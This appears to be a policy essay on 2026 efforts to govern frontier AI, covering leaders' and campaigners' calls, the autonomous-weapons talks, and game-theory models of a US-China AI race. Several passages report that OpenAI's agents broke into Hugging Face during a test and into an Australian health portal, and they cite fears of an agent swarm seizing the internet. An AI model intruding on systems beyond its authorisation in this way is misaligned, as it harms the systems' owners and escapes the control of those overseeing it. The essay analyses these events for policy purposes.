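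A rule requiring companies to test models before deployment would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because the breach happened during a test. In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, addressed this problem. They wanted developers to keep models with advanced hacking abilities disconnected from outside networks at first, and an international body to set standards for containing them, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The campaigners' statement comes closer to these proposals than the leaders' call does, because it covers models that a company uses only internally.

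### Has the end-of-2026 request been met?

By 5 December 2026, governments had not agreed on red lines, and none of the organisers' intermediate steps had worked as planned. The New Delhi declaration focused on AI's benefits, the Geneva co-chairs did not list red lines among their areas of emerging agreement, and the UN panel's September brief made no policy recommendations.

The leaders' call is the closest thing to the joint statement by willing states that the organisers had hoped for. But the organisers wanted that statement to launch negotiations on a binding treaty, and the leaders only proposed exploring an institution.

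A later text, the Paris Call for AI Safety, moved slightly closer to what campaigners wanted. On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron brought together governments and seven technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, for the call. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt their models. Their evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would list non-sensitive results. Participants also supported clarifying who is responsible when something goes wrong.

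Shutdown mechanisms and legal responsibility both appear in the campaigners' statement of 24 September but not in the leaders' call three days earlier. The campaigners may have influenced the change, since CeSIA is based in Paris, but there are other possible sources. Guidelines from 2018, which the red lines organisers cite, already included a duty to shut down systems that escape human control. The summer's incidents had also given any government a reason to ask how a company would stop its own agents.

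CeSIA complained that the Paris Call "lacks teeth" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the meeting and said he would put AI at the forefront of his country's G20 presidency in 2027. The next opportunity for a stronger agreement among large economies may therefore fall after the campaign's deadline.

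### What prompted Norway and Finland?

Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that the initiative responded to concerns from representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). His explanation does not involve campaigners. He had said much the same to the news agency NTB a few days before the launch, arguing that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

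The timing fits his account. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who used to work at Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, then put the chance of this at more than 10%, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts. Within days, Amodei, Altman and Musk were all calling for slower development. By 16 September Støre was in close contact with foreign leaders about AI, and he launched the call five days later. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied "Of course. We're in" ten minutes after Støre wrote to him.

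The Hugging Face breach probably mattered too. The leaders did not name it in their text, but they described something very like it and cited it when explaining the initiative to Politico, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. But OpenAI had disclosed the breach in July, two months before the call. The breach made the September warnings easier to believe, but those warnings and the General Assembly, which would bring dozens of leaders to one city, better explain the timing of the call.

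The argument that the campaigners influenced governments is based on their access to diplomats. The red lines organisers say they engaged with diplomats from over 20 countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months. One workshop took place at IASEAI's conference in Paris. The organisers say the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark sent representatives. Of these eight, the European Commission, Singapore, Canada and Denmark signed the leaders' call on the first day.

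Half is a high proportion, since only about one in ten UN members signed at the launch. However, a government that already worries about AI is more likely both to send someone to a workshop and to sign a statement. The evidence that the workshops had influence would be stronger if governments with little previous interest in AI had attended and then signed.

Norway and Finland are not among the governments that the organisers name. They could be among the other countries whose diplomats the organisers met, but neither leader's public account of the initiative mentions a campaign. The campaigners welcomed the leaders' call in a statement but did not claim credit for it. NGOs readily claim such successes, so the lack of a claim here is some evidence that the campaigners had little to do with the call.

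Campaigners could have reached Støre indirectly, by influencing the company insiders whose warnings alarmed him. The two groups overlap. Pachocki and Clinton had signed the red lines call, and in July 2026 staff from several rival companies asked Washington to support an international effort on AI, according to Fortune (2026). But insiders such as Hubinger at Anthropic already had their own evidence of what their companies' models could do.

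It is more plausible that campaigners supplied some of the ideas. Støre and Stubb produced their text quickly, and officials in a hurry usually borrow. Letters and scientists' statements had called for thresholds, verification and an international institution for years. But the ideas could also have come from elsewhere. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators nine days before the leaders asked companies to give evaluators sufficient access, and thresholds were already in the Seoul commitments that companies signed in 2024. The public record suggests that company warnings prompted the text, but the origin of its wording will remain unclear unless someone releases an early draft.

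### Too slow or too weak?

AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group in Berlin, thought the leaders had misunderstood the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology. A treaty would take years to negotiate, while the companies could carry on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce European legislation and existing laws against hacking. He predicted that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

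Spielkamp is right that existing law can be applied sooner than a new treaty. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, partly agreed with him, telling Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. But hacking laws usually require intent, and OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor might struggle to convict anyone. Spielkamp's remedy also depends on Brussels and Washington acting, because countries such as Kenya and Singapore cannot enforce European law for them.

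On the day of the launch, NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes. He conceded that it was a fair question, but said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means it had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). This is a reasonable defence of a small country's diplomacy, but it does not explain why the EU should wait for a treaty before enforcing its own law, when it could enforce the law and pursue a treaty at the same time.

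The Future of Life Institute supported the leaders' aim but thought their demands were too weak. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), wanted every country to license AI developers, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on recursive self-improvement, and exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. Exclusion is the only one of these measures that a country without its own laboratories could use against a foreign company. It would also hurt a country such as Singapore, whose people depend on foreign AI, and losing a small market might not persuade a company to change.

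Four days later, Brakel (2026), the institute's policy director, called the proposed institution and company inspections "excellent first steps, but we need more" in *We must pressure AI companies*. He asked countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. He also warned governments not to give companies a liability shield in exchange for cooperating. AlgorithmWatch and the Future of Life Institute disagree about whether a treaty is worth pursuing now, but both want executives to face punishment under national law. The leaders' call does not mention liability.

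Over 60 civil society organisations and experts asked for much more than the institute did, calling for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). In Norway, the AI professor Morten Goodwin said Støre's AI appeal had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*).

Stubb chose at least some of this weakness deliberately. He said countries could compete, cooperate or slow development, and that he preferred cooperation. He wanted an institution within the UN like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but kept other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved, a reference to Donald Trump's dislike of the UN. The day after the launch, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would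 reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

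## What does the campaign against autonomous weapons show?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have wanted a treaty for more than 13 years, while the red lines campaign gave governments 15 months to reach an agreement. The autonomous weapons campaign is therefore the longest test yet of whether independent organisations can move states towards a binding rule on AI. Most governments now support the campaigners, but when states met in Geneva in November 2026, they again put off deciding whether any new rules would be binding.

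An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself after somebody activates it. It compares what its sensors detect with a target description that people gave it in advance. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. A drone whose pilot approves every strike is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. The laws of war already apply to all autonomous weapons, so an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Campaigners want a dedicated treaty because they doubt that an attacker can meet these obligations without knowing what the weapon will hit.

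### Why one state can block the talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. They have not adopted a new law regulating a weapon in 30 years, according to *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, Antena 3's Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting.

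The convention's advantage is its membership, which includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. A protocol they all accepted would cover many of the countries most able to build these weapons. But each of them can refuse a protocol, or agree only to a very weak one.

### Getting onto the agenda

Human Rights Watch and several other NGOs formed Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in April 2013. Between those dates, Human Rights Watch published the report that first drew wide attention to autonomous weapons. The UN put the subject on its agenda at the end of 2013, and the Geneva discussions began in 2014.

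There is fairly good evidence that the campaign had attracted attention by this stage, since the agenda item followed about a year after the report. However, Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, also asked governments in 2013 to suspend work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules.

### Eight years of expert talks

Campaigners had access to the Geneva meetings but could not overcome the consensus rule. In 2018, 26 countries supported a total ban, according to Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*. Mary Wareham, then the campaign's coordinator, named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents of formal negotiations. The experts, who had not agreed on a definition, recommended more talks.

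The campaign had more success with wording. In 2013 Article 36, a small British NGO in the coalition, began arguing for "meaningful human control" over attacks. The principles that governments agreed in 2019 omit the phrase and instead require people to remain responsible for the use of these weapons at all times, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can accept responsibility for an attack without having chosen the target. The phrase still spread, and Nigeria's defence minister used it in a speech in September 2026. Its spread is better evidence of influence than We Canada's loosely matching text at Rio+20, because one NGO promoted the phrase so early.

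The convention's members hold a review conference every five years. By the December 2021 conference, 68 states had called for a legal instrument, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and the conference agreed only to more discussion. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who spoke for the campaign, told Fortune (2021) that it was "a complete failure". Verity Coyle of Amnesty International said determined states should now negotiate elsewhere, as others had done to ban landmines and cluster munitions.

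### The role of the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has pressed for binding rules alongside the campaign. Unlike an ordinary NGO, it has a formal role that states gave it under the Geneva Conventions, and its lawyers regularly advise armed forces on the laws of war. The ICRC would therefore be harder for governments to dismiss as activist than Stop Killer Robots.

The ICRC asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, which used to campaign for a general ban, now asks for something very similar. This more moderate position probably helped both organisations win over more states. But France and Germany had also proposed a mixture of prohibitions and regulations by 2022, so the idea was not the ICRC's alone.

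In October 2023 the ICRC's president and UN Secretary-General António Guterres jointly called for new international law on autonomous weapons, and Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. An NGO could hardly have set governments such a deadline, though they were still free to ignore his.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution, as the Arms Control Association explains. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on such texts before the full Assembly does.

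| Vote | For | Against | What the resolution called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | A report by the secretary-general on states' views |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | Informal talks in New York, including NGOs |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | Completion of the experts' work, with future negotiations in view |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiations on rules |

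The three full Assembly votes had 11, 15 and 7 abstentions. The 2024 resolution led to a meeting in New York in May 2025, which the ICRC, NGOs and officials from 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

The total hardly changed after 2024, but the countries voting against did. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia opposed the resolution in the November 2023 committee vote, according to the United Nations. In October 2026, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). India no longer voted against, but the campaigners now faced open opposition from the world's largest military power. The United States had also changed its vote on a related resolution about military AI, from yes in 2024 to no in 2025. It objected that the 2025 text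 could lead towards a system of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

These votes show influence on wording, and the text became stronger over three years. However, a government that votes for negotiations does not commit to limiting its own weapons. Countries without such weapons can vote yes without giving anything up, so a majority of this size is weak evidence that producers will accept limits.

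### The attempt to start negotiations in 2026

In Geneva, the expert group finished three years of work on 5 September 2026 by adopting a report by consensus. The report included text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which the experts had lacked in 2018. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that although states had significantly watered the report down, a record number of them now supported negotiations.

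On 23 September, while company leaders were briefing the Security Council, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons held a forum at Nigeria House in New York. Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines sponsored it with the ICRC, the UN human rights office, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), Austria's foreign minister said that states should not waste the agreed text and must decide in November to begin negotiations. Nigeria's defence minister said that rules would also have to reassure states that restraint would not endanger their legitimate security interests.

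A non-profit that co-sponsors a forum with six governments has unusually good access, but this forum probably did more to display the governments' support for negotiations than to create it. Four of the six (Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Mexico) later joined Ireland, New Zealand and Panama in formally proposing negotiations. But Austria, Brazil and Mexico had supported a treaty for years, and more than 70 states had said earlier in September that they were ready to negotiate.

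The review conference opened on 16 November. Russia immediately blocked the agenda by demanding that observers, who include NGOs, speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while Stop Killer Robots puts the number of supporters worldwide at 130. The Guardian lists France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law, but NPR reports that they called for a strict timetable to negotiate one.

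Russia and the United States resist a binding treaty for different reasons. Russia traditionally refuses to commit itself in advance, according to Stern. The American delegation argued in 2021 that a non-binding text would clarify what existing law requires and encourage responsible behaviour, and that autonomous weapons could be more precise. Diplomats told the Guardian that in 2026 the Russians had obstructed the talks in bad faith while the Americans had looked for a compromise. Washington said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over these weapons that week, but it still would not accept a binding treaty.

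On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Because the group will still work by consensus, Russia or the United States can block the rules or prevent them from becoming binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

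The campaign has now obtained a commitment, but only to a procedure. The campaigners deserve some credit for this, because without them the subject might never have been on the convention's agenda. On Betsill and Corell's scale, the campaign's influence is medium, because the process has not yet produced any rules.

There is no good evidence that the campaign has influenced how armies behave. Experts told the news agency DPA that they had seen no proof of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, but activists say drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts. Even if no such weapons have been used, the reason may be that armies lacked sufficiently reliable ones.

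### Landmines and nuclear weapons

Campaigners for a landmine ban faced the same consensus rule. In 1996 the convention's members agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing states to write a ban outside the convention. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of NGOs founded in 1992, worked closely with these governments. The United States asked for exceptions and left the talks when the others refused. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed the treaty.

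The supporters won a complete ban quickly by going ahead without the major powers. More than 160 states eventually joined, and members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, so the treaty clearly changed behaviour. It also had some effect on outsiders, since the United States used almost no such mines for decades.

The supporters lost any influence over Russia, China and India, which never joined the mine ban treaty. That mattered more when the threat of war returned. Russia laid mines across Ukraine, and the United States agreed in 2024 to supply mines to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Finland's president, who launched the leaders' call on frontier AI that September, leads a country that has just given up one such ban because Russia, a dangerous neighbour, had never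 accepted it.

The nuclear weapons ban had less practical effect. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, launched in 2007, and sympathetic governments held conferences about the human consequences of nuclear war. They then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where nuclear powers could not veto it. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the treaty, which came into force in 2021.

The nuclear ban treaty gave its supporters a legal prohibition and an argument for persuading banks and pension funds to stop investing in nuclear weapons. But no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since, and none has given up a warhead because of the treaty. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members include the five recognised nuclear powers, has hardly done better. Its members failed to reach consensus at their review conference in May 2026, according to UA.News'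 *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*.

The results differed largely because many countries that signed the landmine treaty had mines to destroy, whereas the countries that joined the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention might have results somewhere between the two. Many countries that could make or buy such weapons would give something up by joining, but those whose armies are most advanced in using them would probably stay out. Beatrice Fihn, who led the nuclear campaign in 2017, now works on autonomous weapons as the founder of Lex International. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes her describing the November decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

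### Which lessons carry over to frontier AI?

Landmine campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost their legs. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have less direct evidence. Drones caused 80% of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan, according to UN figures in KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026), but people controlled those drones remotely. Frontier AI safety groups have even less evidence to show, because the Hugging Face breach killed nobody. Ethics groups can point to people whom chatbots have encouraged to harm themselves, but a law inspired by those cases might not limit recursive self-improvement at all.

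The problem of definition applies more closely to frontier AI. An inspector can identify a landmine by examining it, but diplomats have to define an autonomous weapon by what it does, and they took 12 years to agree on a text. Many proposed red lines for frontier AI raise the same difficulty, though capability thresholds could reduce it because evaluators can measure capabilities. But if diplomats also took 12 years to agree on a threshold, the models it was written for would no longer be in use.

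Military secrecy makes it hard to know whether a ban on autonomous weapons is working. Two drones that look identical might run different software, and armies rarely publish enough to show how much a person was involved in a particular strike. Frontier AI is more open to outsiders, since companies have let METR examine their unreleased models. This openness may not last, as the American government has already stopped its testing centre from publishing assessments. It also does not extend to military uses, because armed forces have much less reason than companies to let a non-profit examine their systems.

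Autonomous weapons have many potential producers. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build some of them. The most advanced AI models, by contrast, come from only a few companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China. Negotiators would have fewer parties to persuade, although weaker models can also do damage. But having so few developers also makes the landmine campaign harder to copy. If most countries banned dangerous frontier models but the United States and China did not, they would give up something that few of them could build, much as the members of the nuclear weapons ban did.

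## Do states have reason to coordinate on frontier AI?

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China has 15% and the European Union has about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). An agreement to slow or limit frontier AI would therefore achieve little unless Washington and Beijing both had reason to keep it. Even if they did not like or trust each other, each would have reason to keep it if it expected restraint to serve it better than going ahead as fast as it could, given what it thought the other would do.

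### Reasons to refuse

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If the first country to build far more capable AI gained a lasting military and economic advantage, a government that slowed down could fall permanently behind. Even Amodei, who had just called for a slowdown, wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

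Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. A small lead in frontier models does not obviously turn into military domination, because factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics matter too. If AI did become powerful enough to make all these irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But how much the winner would gain is a crucial question, because restraint is much easier to sustain if the gain is modest.

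China's government has a different reason to refuse. Its companies are behind, so a slowdown that applied equally to both countries could preserve the American lead. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto's post also records. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel compares this to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind.

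Each side also doubts that the other would keep its word. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, said he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and predicted that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property (Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*). On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training a model on the answers of someone else's model. China called the accusation groundless. Kimmel recalls a 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement soon failed, partly because neither government trusted the other to judge what counted as intent.

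Private companies complicate any bargain between states, because they build most frontier models and have their own reasons to hurry. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares them to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. American executives often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, but they may fear each other more. If so, a Chinese promise to slow down would do little to relieve the pressure on them.

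Governments also disagree about how large the danger is, and they have no accident statistics to settle it. Geoffrey Hinton estimates a 10 to 20% chance that advanced AI will end humanity within 30 years. A minister who thinks the figure is a hundred times smaller will see little reason to give up an advantage now. Because the technology changes so quickly, that minister can also argue that any limit will be out of date before the other side ratifies it.

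### Reasons to accept

Loss of control gives both governments their strongest shared reason to coordinate, because an escaped system may not stay in the country that built it. Two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that he feared a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He described a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Chinese companies and hospitals would suffer too, even if the agents came from California.

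Neither the American nor the Chinese government would gain if terrorists or criminals used AI to make a biological weapon. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in May that the two countries would discuss ways to keep models away from "nonstate actors". James Lankford, a Republican senator, supported the idea because both countries would face the same kind of threat. Blumenthal, a Democrat, disagreed, so the American debate does not follow the expected party lines. However, several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a rule to keep dangerous models from criminals would restrict them more than it would restrict American companies that keep theirs private.

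An accident mistaken for an attack could also start a conflict that neither side wanted. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). An OpenAI agent has already caused this kind of intrusion by breaching an Australian government health data portal. Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect the United States of attacking it, but China might well have suspected an attack if the portal had been Chinese.

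Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other before setting up a system for reporting such incidents, and only have to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that they should slow AI development together, because a government can warn its rival about a runaway agent and still develop AI at full speed.

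The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 2024 Lima statement show that hostile governments can make agreements. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks the Cold War talks that Amodei mentioned are a good model because they rested on what both sides stood to lose (Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*). But these precedents are weaker evidence that a government will slow a technology on which it expects its whole economy to depend, because nuclear missiles offered no prospect of curing diseases or raising productivity.

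### A game of pacing and racing

A small game helps show when these reasons are enough for states to coordinate. Suppose two states each choose either to pace, developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up, or to race. The numbers below show what one state gets from each choice, depending on what the other does. They are invented, and only their order and relative size matter.

| | The other paces | The other races |
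|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

In the version where racing alone is worth 3, a lone racer gets ahead, but the danger of losing control makes this worse for it than if both had paced. If the chance that the other state paces is *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better when *p* is greater than 2/3. A state that put the chance at 60% would race, for an average of 2.6 instead of 2.4. At 70% it would pace, for 2.8 instead of 2.7. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side wants to cooperate if it feels sure enough that the other will.

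Reassurance no longer works if a state gets 5, rather than 4, by racing when its rival paces. Racing also gets it 2 rather than 0 when its rival races, so it does better by racing whatever it expects its rival to do. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both paced.

A pact with penalties can change the result. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* and that being caught lowers the cheat's payoff by 3. Cheating on a partner that complies then has an expected payoff of 5 − 3*d*, while complying has a payoff of 4, so complying is better when *d* is greater than 1/3. Inspectors could therefore miss many violations and still deter cheating, provided that the penalty was large and certain.

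That threshold assumes that the other state will definitely comply. If it might cheat, and the same penalty applies to any state caught cheating, complying is better only when *p*, the chance that the other state complies, is greater than 2 − 3*d*, where *d* is the chance of detection. Better inspection therefore reduces how much a state needs to trust its partner. With a 40% chance of detection, it would have to be more than 80% sure that its partner would comply, and with a 50% chance, more than 50% sure. Above a two-thirds chance, it would do better to comply whatever its partner did.

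The independent organisations' activities affect different terms in this game. Scientific assessments affect what governments think the payoffs are. For example, a lone racer might get 5 if it keeps control of its AI and −5 if it does not. If scientists convince its government that the chance of losing control is 20%, the expected payoff falls to 3 (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5), and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Dialogue affects *p*, so it can settle an assurance game but cannot by itself solve a prisoner's dilemma. Verification, which checks whether each party does what it promised, affects *d*, but only governments can set the penalty.

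The game leaves out some things that would make cooperation easier and others that would make it harder. Real states interact repeatedly, so one can punish the other's cheating by racing later. But that threat is weak if the cheater has already gained a decisive lead. The game also treats the two states as equals. If China thought that mutual pacing would keep it in second place, it might value that outcome at 2 instead of 4. It could then get no more from keeping a pact than from an open race, so no improvement in detection would give it a reason to sign. Finally, companies do most of the racing, so a government that decides to pace still has to make them comply.

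### Why more information can make a race more dangerous

States can race to varying degrees, giving up a little safety or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice with *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

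A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and it values winning over losing at *s* × *e*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. These effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so more enmity (*e*) or more competitors (*n*) reduces safety. A higher *μ* increases safety because skill then matters more than reducing safety.

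Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

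In one model of an AI race, development is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is behind has reason to take risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut corners to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. In the model, a gap that small would make the leader careless.

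Regular talks between experts could raise the risk, because the experts would learn about each other's progress. But talks might also reduce enmity, and in the full-information column halving enmity cuts the risk for two teams from 67% to 42%. Washington and Beijing can already learn a good deal about each other's models from public releases and test scores, so talks may not reveal much more. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects, and warn that secrecy could make this harder.

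In the model, information about capability increases danger, and the teams cannot see or influence one another's safety levels. A dialogue about how to test for dangerous behaviour, or about what happened in an accident, would therefore not necessarily have the same effect. This fits the suggestion in The Korea Times that the two governments seek "visibility" into what the other fears and what it is doing about it, without attempting a package deal. Organisers could have participants share methods for testing models but not their most capable models' scores.

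An important weakness of the model as a guide to 2026 is that only the winner can cause a disaster, after which the race ends. OpenAI's agents caused trouble during an ordinary test, long before anyone had won the race, and a company in fifth place could have had the same accident.

### Amodei's plan and the antitrust problem

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is the most detailed proposal for pacing from anyone who runs a leading AI company. He writes that he changed his mind because AI's growing ability to build its successors had greatly accelerated progress since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what misaligned agents could do. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He thinks an extra year or two would be worth having now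 because researchers can learn much about these problems from current models.

He sets out three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for its competitors. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, so company leaders came much closer to agreement than their governments did.

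Competition law makes it difficult for AI companies to agree to limit progress. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, their customers could complain that they had formed a cartel, and a safety motive would not necessarily protect them. Shared testing methods would be easier to defend, because each company would still decide when to release its products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

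Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, and a joint slowdown might protect them from rivals that were catching up, so there is some reason for competition law to restrict such agreements. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A legislature could exempt safety agreements from the law, or it could impose the same limits on every company so that they would not need an agreement. The second approach is better for the public, because elected representatives would choose the limits and a court could enforce them.

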